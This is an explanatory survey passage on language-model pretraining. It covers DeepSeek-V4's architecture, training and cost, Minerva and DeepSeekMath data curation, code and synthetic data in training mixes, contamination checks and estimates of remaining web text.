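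Post-training has also made forecasts from pretraining less complete. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average, so a good forecast for the base model would also have applied to the finished one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. The finished Olmo 3 scored more than twice as high as its base model on competition mathematics, a gain that a forecast of the base model's loss would not have included.

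## DeepSeek-V4, a documented pretraining run from start to finish

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers most of the decisions in a large pretraining run, from the number of parameters to the repair of failures. The settings it omits follow those of the previous generation, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

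### Size, text and compute

V4 comes in two sizes, Flash and Pro. Like V3, both are mixture-of-experts models, so only the parameters active for each token count towards training compute:

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
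| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, mostly because it trained on more than twice as much text. This was a quarter of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. These estimates leave out the computation for comparing tokens in attention, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, or 21 per total parameter. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter came from dense models, so it gives no clear guidance here.

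For V4's training text, DeepSeek removed web pages that software had mass-produced from templates, because training on too much machine-made text can degrade a model. It also looked for long documents, such as scientific papers and technical reports. In mid-training it added "agentic" data, which generally means records of multi-step work with tools. Mathematics and code remain core parts of the training text, but DeepSeek, unlike Meta with Llama 3, doesn't give their shares.

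V4 kept V3's tokenizer, which has about 128,000 entries, and added a few special tokens. Some entries combine a punctuation mark with a line break. A prompt that ends in a full stop with no line break can confuse the model, because the two usually appeared as one token in training. DeepSeek randomly splits some of these combined tokens so that the model trains on both forms.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

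Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, enlarging this part adds arithmetic for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer divides the feed-forward part into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. Each layer of V4-Pro has one expert that processes every token and 384 others, from which a router picks 6 for each token.

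The router scores each expert by comparing the token's internal representation with a learned vector for that expert. It picks the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the router picks two. The first two get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their shares of their combined score of 1.5.

The router may send most tokens to a few experts if nothing corrects it. Other chips then have to wait for the ones that hold those experts, and the rarely used experts learn little. The usual remedy was to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because training no longer aims only at prediction. For V3, DeepSeek gave each expert a bias that affects only which experts the router picks. After every step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises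 the bias of underused ones by the same amount. If the first expert in the example had a bias of −0.45, its adjusted score would be 0.45, and the router would pick the second and third experts but still weight them by their original scores.

DeepSeek compared the two methods in a model with 229 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. The model scored 39.6% on MATH with the bias method and 37.2% with the penalty. On HumanEval it scored 46.3% and 40.2%, though on MMLU the penalty did slightly better. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance could explain part of a six-point difference between one run of each method. V4 also uses the bias method, with a very small penalty for extreme imbalance within one text.

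Routing reduces arithmetic but adds traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each V3 layer over 64 chips, and tokens had to travel to their experts and back. These transfers would have taken about as long as the computation, but DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by having each chip compute on one batch while it exchanged data for another. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for the traffic.

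Neither report isolates how much compute the design saves compared with a dense model. The closest evidence is DeepSeek's test of the V3 and largest Llama 3 base models on the Pile, a public collection of varied text. V3 measured 0.548 bits per byte and Llama 0.542, so V3 nearly matched Llama with about 9% of Llama's training compute. Differences in data and other methods probably account for some of that saving.

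### Attention for long inputs

In ordinary attention, the model stores a key and a value for every token it has read. Each new token produces a query, and how well the query matches each key determines how much that key's value contributes to the new token's representation. With a million tokens of input, each new token needs a million comparisons in every layer, and the stored keys and values take up a lot of memory.

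V4 alternates between two attention designs that need less computation. In Compressed Sparse Attention, the model merges the entries for every 4 tokens into one. A small scoring network using low-precision numbers then selects the most relevant merged entries for each new token (1,024 in V4-Pro). In Heavily Compressed Attention, the model merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries for each new token. Both designs also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby text usually matters most.

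At a million tokens, a layer of the sparse type holds 250,000 merged entries, and each new token attends to 1,152 entries in total. In a heavily compressed layer, it attends to about 7,900. The scoring network still checks all 250,000 entries, so computation still grows with the input, but much more slowly. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the stored memory of V3.2. V3.2, an update of V3 with the same number of parameters, already used a form of sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the company compressed attention further in September 2026 by letting layers share their stored entries.

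### Muon and the learning rate

DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, which uses each parameter's own history to set the size of its change. Most parameters belong to matrices, however, and the update to a whole matrix is often strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. V4's optimiser, Muon, breaks the update into independent directions and sets the strength of each to 1. The matrix then changes as much in the weak directions, which may carry useful but rare information, as in the strong ones.

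An exact calculation would be too slow to repeat for every matrix at every step. Muon approximates it with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. DeepSeek's version first scales the update so that no strength is above 1, and then changes each strength *s* ten times by this formula:

s → a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵

In the first eight rounds, *a*, *b* and *c* are 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 and then 0.99, then moves back and forth between about 0.7 and 1.1. In the last two rounds, the constants are 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring the strength to 1.01 and then 1.00. A strength that starts at 0.9 also ends at 1.00.

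DeepSeek credits Muon with faster learning and steadier training but gives no figure for either. Wen and colleagues tested Muon and other optimisers and found that even the best lost most of its advantage over AdamW as models grew. Muon may therefore have saved little compute in training V4.

Muon can also let the match scores between queries and keys grow until training breaks down. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had this problem with Kimi K2, which it trained with Muon in 2025. Its solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce queries and keys whenever the scores pass a limit. DeepSeek did not use QK-Clip for V4 because the new attention design let it rescale the queries and the stored entries to a standard size just before matching them, which keeps the scores from growing too large.

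DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's learning rate to 0.0002 over the first 2,000 steps, held it there for most of the run and lowered it to a tenth of that near the end. For Llama 3, Meta planned a slow decline over almost the whole run. With a constant rate, a team can decide later when to stop, since it only has to time the final drop. The disadvantage is that tests during the run understate how good the model will be after the drop. For V3, DeepSeek estimated this early by keeping a running average of the model's parameters.

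### Eight-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek says little about number formats in V4's pretraining beyond mentioning its existing 8-bit training framework, so the details here come from V3. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and chips can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. The program scales each group of numbers so that the largest one fits, and a single very large number can cause the small ones in its group to be rounded to zero. For V3, DeepSeek scaled the numbers that pass between layers in groups of 128, which limits an outlier's effect to its own group.

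The team also found that its Nvidia H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when they added up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. This is a milder version of the problem that stops a running total at 2,048. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moved the partial sum into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. It kept the router, the attention calculation and the output layer in higher precision throughout.

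In two test models trained on about 1 trillion tokens, the loss with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek considers this within the normal randomness of training. But at a loss of 2, 0.25% is 0.005. The bias method of routing lowered the loss by the same amount in a test of a 1-billion-parameter model, from 2.258 to 2.253. An error at the 0.25% limit could therefore cancel out a gain that the team thought worth having.

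### Instability and its remedies

V3's training went unusually smoothly, and the team never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. V4's training went less smoothly, even though DeepSeek had taken precautions. One precaution was to limit how much the numbers passed between layers could grow. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running stream of numbers. V4 has four parallel streams and learns how to mix them at each layer. Earlier versions of this design often became unstable in deep models, where even modest growth compounds. An increase of 10% per layer would multiply the numbers by more than 300 over V4-Pro's 61 layers. DeepSeek requires the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1, so the mixing cannot amplify the streams.

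Loss spikes occurred anyway. Returning to a saved copy of the model stopped them only temporarily. The team traced the spikes to extremely large values in the expert layers and found that the router seemed to make the problem worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies for the spikes. In anticipatory routing, the program uses a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose the experts, while the rest of the model uses the current ones. A sudden change in the parameters then can't immediately change which experts the tokens go to. Anticipatory routing adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so the program turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off. The other remedy limits certain values inside the experts to 10, and DeepSeek applied it throughout both runs. DeepSeek acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works. It doesn't report how many spikes there were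 or how much time it lost to them.

DeepSeek also rewrote much of its software so that repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result. Engineers can then reproduce a spike to look for its cause.

### Extending to a million tokens

V3 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens throughout its main stage. DeepSeek then ran 1,000 steps with sequences of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 with 128,000. These steps processed about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, but used 119,000 GPU-hours. That is about five times as many GPU-hours per token as in the main stage, mainly because attention needs much more compute per token on long sequences.

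For V4, DeepSeek moved to longer texts much earlier. The sequence length rose from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and then 1 million. V4-Flash used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention at a length of 64,000. This implies that it spent most of its 32 trillion tokens on sequences at least that long, which would have taken far more compute with V3's attention. V4-Pro kept ordinary attention for longer.

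V4-Pro's base model scored 51.5% on LongBench-V2, a test of long-document comprehension, compared with 40.2% for V3.2's. In a retrieval test on the finished models, accuracy was steady up to 128,000 tokens and fell beyond that. At 1 million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9.

### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. It hasn't said which chips it used to train V4. Huawei said at the launch that V4 was trained partly on its chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. The newspaper also reports that DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but hasn't said whether they were subject to export bans.

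In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the work to a Huawei-led team. The claim doesn't cover pretraining, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

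The technical evidence points to Nvidia chips. A model starts training from random parameter values, and traces of those values can survive in the finished model. Will DePue recovered such traces from V4-Flash and reproduced them on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are under US export restrictions. He notes in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that the match supports, but does not prove, the conclusion that training also ran on Blackwell chips.

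Reports about the next model support the same conclusion. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper, STAR Market Daily, for the plan. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the plan as extending DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei from running models to training them fully. DeepSeek most likely pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Huawei chips for some other part of the work, but it hasn't confirmed this.

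### What V3's published cost covers

DeepSeek calculated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The company explicitly excluded earlier research and test runs on architecture, algorithms and data from its cost figure. The V3 report describes some of these tests. DeepSeek trained four models of about 16 billion parameters and four of about 229 billion to evaluate its routing method and a method that predicts two tokens at a time. By the 6ND rule, these eight runs used about 11% as much compute as V3's pretraining. That doesn't include the 8-bit trials, failed ideas, salaries, data collection or the development of R1, the reasoning model whose answers the team used in V3's post-training. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took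 up between a tenth and a quarter of research spending at other companies, so DeepSeek's full cost could be much larger than its published figure.

The figure has often been quoted without this context. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* gives $6 million as the cost of training R1 and contrasts it with the billions that OpenAI has invested. This compares the cost of one model's final training run with the spending of a whole company.

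V3's final run was cheap mainly because the model needed few operations for each token. Each chip carried out about 340 trillion useful operations a second, fewer than the 400 trillion that each of Meta's chips managed with 16-bit arithmetic, so the run missed much of the theoretical speedup from 8-bit arithmetic. At the same cost per operation, V4-Pro's pretraining would have cost about $16 million, but DeepSeek hasn't published a figure.

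### Scores before and after post-training

The V3 base model scored 61.6% on MATH and 65.2% on HumanEval. The largest Llama 3 base model, tested the same way, scored 49.0% and 54.9%, even though it was slightly better at predicting the Pile. The likely reason is that DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in V3's training text.

For V4, DeepSeek compared the base models with that of V3.2, using a newer version of its tests:

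| Base model score (%) | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use software libraries) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

V4-Pro used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, but its gains in mathematics were small and its results in coding were mixed. Its factual recall score nearly doubled. V4-Flash matched or beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a third of the active parameters, which suggests the new data and methods were more efficient.

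After post-training, the chat version of V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and 40.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. V4's post-training was more elaborate. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. The finished models can answer directly or reason at length first:

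| Finished model score (%) | Flash, direct | Pro, direct | Flash, longest reasoning | Pro, longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics contest) | 40.8 | 31.7 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard contest problems) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 33.0 | 38.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 55.2 | 56.8 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 49.1 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 23.1 | 45.0 | 34.1 | 57.9 |

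Pro had nearly four times Flash's pretraining compute. With both set to reason longest, the two models scored almost the same on HMMT and LiveCodeBench, though both are close to the maximum score there. Pro led by five points on Apex, where there is more room to improve, and by much more on Terminal Bench and factual recall. For contest problems, learning to reason at length therefore mattered far more than the larger base model. Flash and Pro share the same pretraining methods and largely the same data, so comparing them shows the value of extra size and compute but not how much the methods and data contributed.

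### How far the report applies to closed laboratories

V4 is better evidence of the engineering problems labs face than of how OpenAI or Anthropic solves them. Any company that trains a very large mixture-of-experts model has to balance its experts, control rounding errors and keep its chips busy. Closed labs can also read the research that DeepSeek drew on, including the work on Muon. But their solutions may differ because they use different equipment. For V3, DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines because the links between machines were slow, and it dropped this limit for V4. A lab with faster links might never have needed the limit.

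Another reason for caution is that V4-Pro used less compute than Meta used in 2024, and OpenAI's 2026 budget would pay for far larger runs. DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning was three to six months behind the best closed models, but that estimate compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether the gap arose in pretraining.

DeepSeek also withholds some of the same information as its closed rivals. It released the finished models and code for running them, but not the training text or the proportions of its data mix. It didn't publish separate tests of most of V4's changes, so outsiders can't tell which of them produced the gains, and DeepSeek may not know either. It says that it kept many components because it had already tested them, that this made the design complicated, and that it still has to work out which parts are essential.

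## Minerva and later training data for mathematics and code

DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama 3 in mathematics probably came from its training text, and Google's Minerva is an older and cleaner example of the same effect. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took three sizes of PaLM, Google's general language model at the time, and trained them further on technical text using next-token prediction. Each Minerva model can be compared with the PaLM model of the same size, and the main difference between the two is the extra training.

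### What Google added to PaLM

The technical text contained 38.5 billion tokens, 17.5 billion from mathematical web pages and 21 billion from papers on the arXiv preprint server. Each source supplied 47.5% of the training mix, and PaLM's general text supplied the other 5%. The team looked for web pages that used MathJax, a tool for displaying formulas in browsers, and preserved the mathematical notation, which careless cleaning can destroy. The smallest model trained for about four passes through the technical text, and the largest for less than one.

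| Parameters | Extra training tokens | PaLM on MATH | Minerva on MATH | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the last column, Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem (64 for the largest model, 256 for the others), and a program picked the most common final answer. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, a vote over 256 attempts will almost always pick the right answer.

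The extra text raised MATH scores more than extra size did. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored three times as high as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On GSM8K, however, the largest model improved only from 56.5% to 58.8%, while the 62-billion-parameter model went from 33.0% to 52.4%. The largest PaLM may have already known most of what a model can learn about school word problems from technical text, or 26 billion tokens may have been too few. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the largest model also had the least extra training.

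Lewkowycz and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on MATH, which helped PaLM but not Minerva. Minerva had apparently already learned from the broader technical text whatever it could have learned from the practice problems. In 256 attempts per problem, the middle-sized Minerva model found the right final answer at least once for 84.5% of the problems. Some of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the team estimated that the model genuinely solved more than 68% of the problems. The model could therefore reach many solutions that it didn't usually give, and later reinforcement learning could make it give them more often.

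### How DeepSeek found mathematical pages

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, trained a classifier to find mathematics on the web. They used 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical pages, as positive examples and 500,000 other pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as negative ones. The classifier was fast and scored each page by its words and short phrases. The team ran it on the 40 billion Common Crawl pages left after removing duplicates and kept the highest-scoring pages, which totalled 40 billion tokens.

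This first pass missed a lot because the positive examples were too similar. The team grouped the results by website. If the classifier had picked more than 10% of a site's pages, people marked the site's mathematical sections, such as the questions on mathoverflow.net. The team added the pages the classifier had missed in those sections to the positive examples, then retrained the classifier and ran it again. In the fourth round, nearly 98% of what it found was already in the collection, so the team stopped, with 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens.

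To test the result, the team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each of several collections, for 150 billion tokens each time:

| Collection | Size in tokens | Passes through it | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile (over 85% arXiv papers) | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (web pages, papers, code) | 51.9 billion | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
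| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 billion | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

Training repeated the smaller collections many times, so the final scores reflect each collection's size as well as its quality. The DeepSeekMath model was already ahead at 50 billion tokens, a fairer point of comparison because the model trained on Proof-Pile-2 had completed only one pass through its data.

MathPile's poor result surprised Shao and colleagues, since developers commonly train models on arXiv papers to improve their mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at both GSM8K and MATH after training on either MathPile or a second collection made only of arXiv papers. Half of Minerva's extra training was on such papers, so its gains may have come mostly from the web pages. But the team didn't test larger models or arXiv papers mixed with other text, and they still used arXiv papers for 10% of their own final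 training mix.

DeepSeek used that mix to further train a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already trained on code. After 500 billion more tokens, the model's MATH score had risen from 12.5% to 36.2%, above the largest Minerva's 33.6%. By the 6ND rule, this extra training took about 2.1 × 10^22 operations, a quarter of what Google used for the extra training of the largest Minerva, which is 77 times larger.

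### Does code improve other reasoning?

DeepSeek started from a code model because of another experiment, again with 1.3 billion parameters. It compared four ways of arriving at 150 billion tokens of mathematics:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MATH, answered with a Python program | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| 400 billion general tokens, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% | 6.7% | 12.8% |
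| 400 billion code tokens, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 13.5% | 29.3% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that code training improves mathematical reasoning. The evidence is good for problems solved with a Python program but thin for problems solved in words. On the latter, training on code before mathematics, rather than on general text, raised the MATH score by 0.9 points, about 45 of its 5,000 test problems, and mixing code with mathematics gave a lower score than mathematics alone. Training on mathematics after code also lowered the model's HumanEval score from 25.0% to 12.2%.

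Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, looked at tasks outside mathematics. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, world knowledge by up to 4.2%, and the win rate of a model's written answers in comparisons by up to 6.6%. Coding improved twelvefold. The percentages are relative, so an 8.2% gain would lift a score of 50% to about 54%. Their models had 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, according to VentureBeat, and the team expects the result to hold in larger ones but lacked the resources to check.

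Code can replace much of the prose in a model's training data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the text with Python, with five runs for each mix. Average performance on 19 language tasks held steady until code made up more than half of the training data. Two tasks improved sharply as soon as any code was added. One was bAbI, a reasoning test, and the team suggests that code had taught the models to keep track of things over long stretches of text.

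The average hides losses on some tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixes with 25%, 35% and 45% code. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag (correlation of −0.94) and PIQA (−0.77), which test everyday physical situations. This may be because code contains few descriptions of the physical world. Scores on some tests of social and scientific reasoning rose with more code, but those correlations were mostly weak and, with only three levels of code, could easily be noise.

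The kind of code may matter too. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuning rather than pretraining, found that code from a limited range of complexity beat a broad mix in 20 of 24 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a comparison counted as a win if any one of several ranges beat the mix.

*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) is a better-controlled experiment that varied only 30% of the training text. More practice on a task led to a detectable improvement in 14 of 27 tasks. The experiment also tested a program that changed the mix during training according to the model's losses. Within 5,000 steps, the program had cut the source best matched to coding to under 5% of the mix. The resulting model did worse than all three models trained on fixed mixes, so loss alone is not a reliable guide to choosing data for better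 coding.

### Text written by models

A team that has already collected the best pages can have a language model write more. The simplest method is to have the model rephrase existing passages. This keeps the content but changes the words, so a model trained on both versions is less likely to memorise the wording. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) tests this on Python code. Its pipeline removes files with syntax errors, then files that score badly with a style checker, then files with comments in languages other than English and Japanese. A model then rewrites the rest. Continuing the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the output of each step shows whether a gain came from filtering or from rewriting.

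Other methods add information that the original leaves out. A finished program doesn't record how the programmer planned it, looked things up and fixed mistakes. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) uses models to invent a plausible record of that work for existing software projects, with each record ending in the project's real code. The average project grows from about 4,900 tokens of code to about 12,100 tokens of planning, tool use and code.

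Much of this text comes from models stronger than the one in training. SKT, a South Korean company, pretrained its A.X K2 model on 8.2 trillion tokens and, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), made new synthetic data partly with stronger open models. It also greatly increased the share of data on software engineering and tool use. Some of the benefit may therefore come from transferring a stronger model's ability to a weaker one, which can't help a laboratory whose own model is already the best available.

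Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that training on generated text can help even when the text doesn't come from a stronger model. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, had it generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on both the real and generated text. The loss fell from 3.57 to about 3.43. The generated text couldn't contain facts from outside the original 200 million tokens, so the second model must have learned more from the same material. Kim and colleagues credit the real text with preventing the harm that training on generated text can do.

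Outsiders can't measure how much synthetic text contributes to leading models. Even developers that release their models, such as Moonshot AI with Kimi K2, keep their synthetic text private. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) criticizes the developers of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other models for publishing neither the synthetic data they rely on for reinforcement learning in tool use nor a detailed account of how they made it.

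### When to add the specialised text

Minerva's extra training would now count as mid-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) applies two stages of mid-training to Llama to prepare it for reinforcement learning. The first stage keeps the learning rate steady and is meant to improve the model's mathematics in general. The second lowers the rate while training separate copies on different data mixes, which produces models with different styles of reasoning. New text has a stronger effect while the rate is falling, and this stage is short, so trying several mixes takes little compute.

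Kim and colleagues used OctoThinker's setup to find out how much text such training needs. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on filtered mathematical web pages:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before mid-training | 28.2% | 6.9% | 35.1% |
| After 73 billion tokens, original settings | 49.5% | 23.4% | 44.8% |
| After 4 billion tokens, original settings | 38.4% | 14.4% | 39.0% |
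| Same 4 billion tokens, repeated in smaller batches | 44.1% | 19.7% | 42.6% |
| Eight such models combined | 53.0% | 23.5% | 45.3% |

Mid-training more than tripled the MATH score, and making better use of 4 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 73 billion. However, running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one.

Some teams add worked reasoning much earlier. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) adds it from the start of a 1-trillion-token pretraining run and reports gains of 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code over a model without it. A large, varied set of examples helped more than a small, high-quality one. But worked reasoning can't fully replace ordinary text. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), small models learned facts about invented people and then answered questions that required following a chain of two to four relationships.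 Training on a mixture of plain facts and reasoning examples worked better than training on either alone, and the longest chains needed a larger share of plain facts.

The boundary between training stages is also becoming less clear. Training for the open K2-Horizon models includes records of tool use from the point where longer texts are introduced, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes mid-training and post-training data together because the team doesn't separate the stages. Comparing such a model's "base" and "finished" scores would no longer isolate what it learned from pretraining on ordinary text.

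### Test problems in the training text

Training text chosen for its mathematics is also the most likely to contain test problems and their solutions. Such overlap, called contamination, can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues knew that some MATH problems were on the web, so they checked Minerva for contamination in three ways.

The Minerva researchers took the 100 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's votes agreed most strongly, since it was most likely to have memorised those, and searched the mathematical web pages for similar wording. They read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none was one of the 100 problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and its accuracy did not clearly drop. Finally, they compared its correct solutions with the official ones.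 For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of 256 attempts nearly reproduced the official solution. This was the strongest sign of contamination they found, but most of these solutions were short and could have matched by chance. Leaving out the similar solutions hardly changed the voting score.

These checks make it unlikely that memorised answers explain a rise from 4.4% to 27.6%. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because the search covered neither the arXiv papers nor PaLM's original training text.

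DeepSeek tried to keep test problems out of its training data by deleting any passage that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or answer. For shorter test texts, it looked for exact matches. This filter catches copies but misses translated or reworded problems. Synthetic data makes the gap more serious, because a model that has memorised a test problem could reproduce it in new words that the filter would miss.

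### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the total amount of public text written by people. In a later revision, they put Google's index at about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, their central estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

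Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, by their estimate, but training on it several times could be equivalent to having three to five times as much. These adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets contained around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. They would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if that trend continued, most likely in 2028, and perhaps a year earlier if developers kept training small models on unusually large amounts of text. Private messages and social media might delay this by a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy.

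The allowance for repetition comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained about 400 models on repeated text. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens with an "effective" number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of different text, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* measures how quickly repeats lose their value, and the fit put it at about 15. With 100 billion tokens of text, the formula gives:

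| Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
| No limit | – | 1.6 trillion |

Training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained with four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained with a single pass through 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a team short of text should put more of its extra compute into further passes than into a larger model.

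The formula implies that more passes over the same text never hurt, but some of the models got worse after many passes, and the fit excludes most of those runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that each further pass does more damage than the last, especially in large models with little text. The best number of passes also depends on how a team sets its budget. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which larger models did best with slightly more repetition when training tokens grew in step with parameters.

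Laboratories rarely need to repeat all their training text and are more likely to repeat scarce text, such as good mathematics, while using ordinary web pages once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the formulas to this case. But Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the training text 100 times made a model significantly worse.

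### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were limited but compute were not. They note that compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows about 3%. With 200 million tokens, the usual approach of making more passes over the text and training larger models soon stopped lowering the loss. Its best loss was 3.75, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

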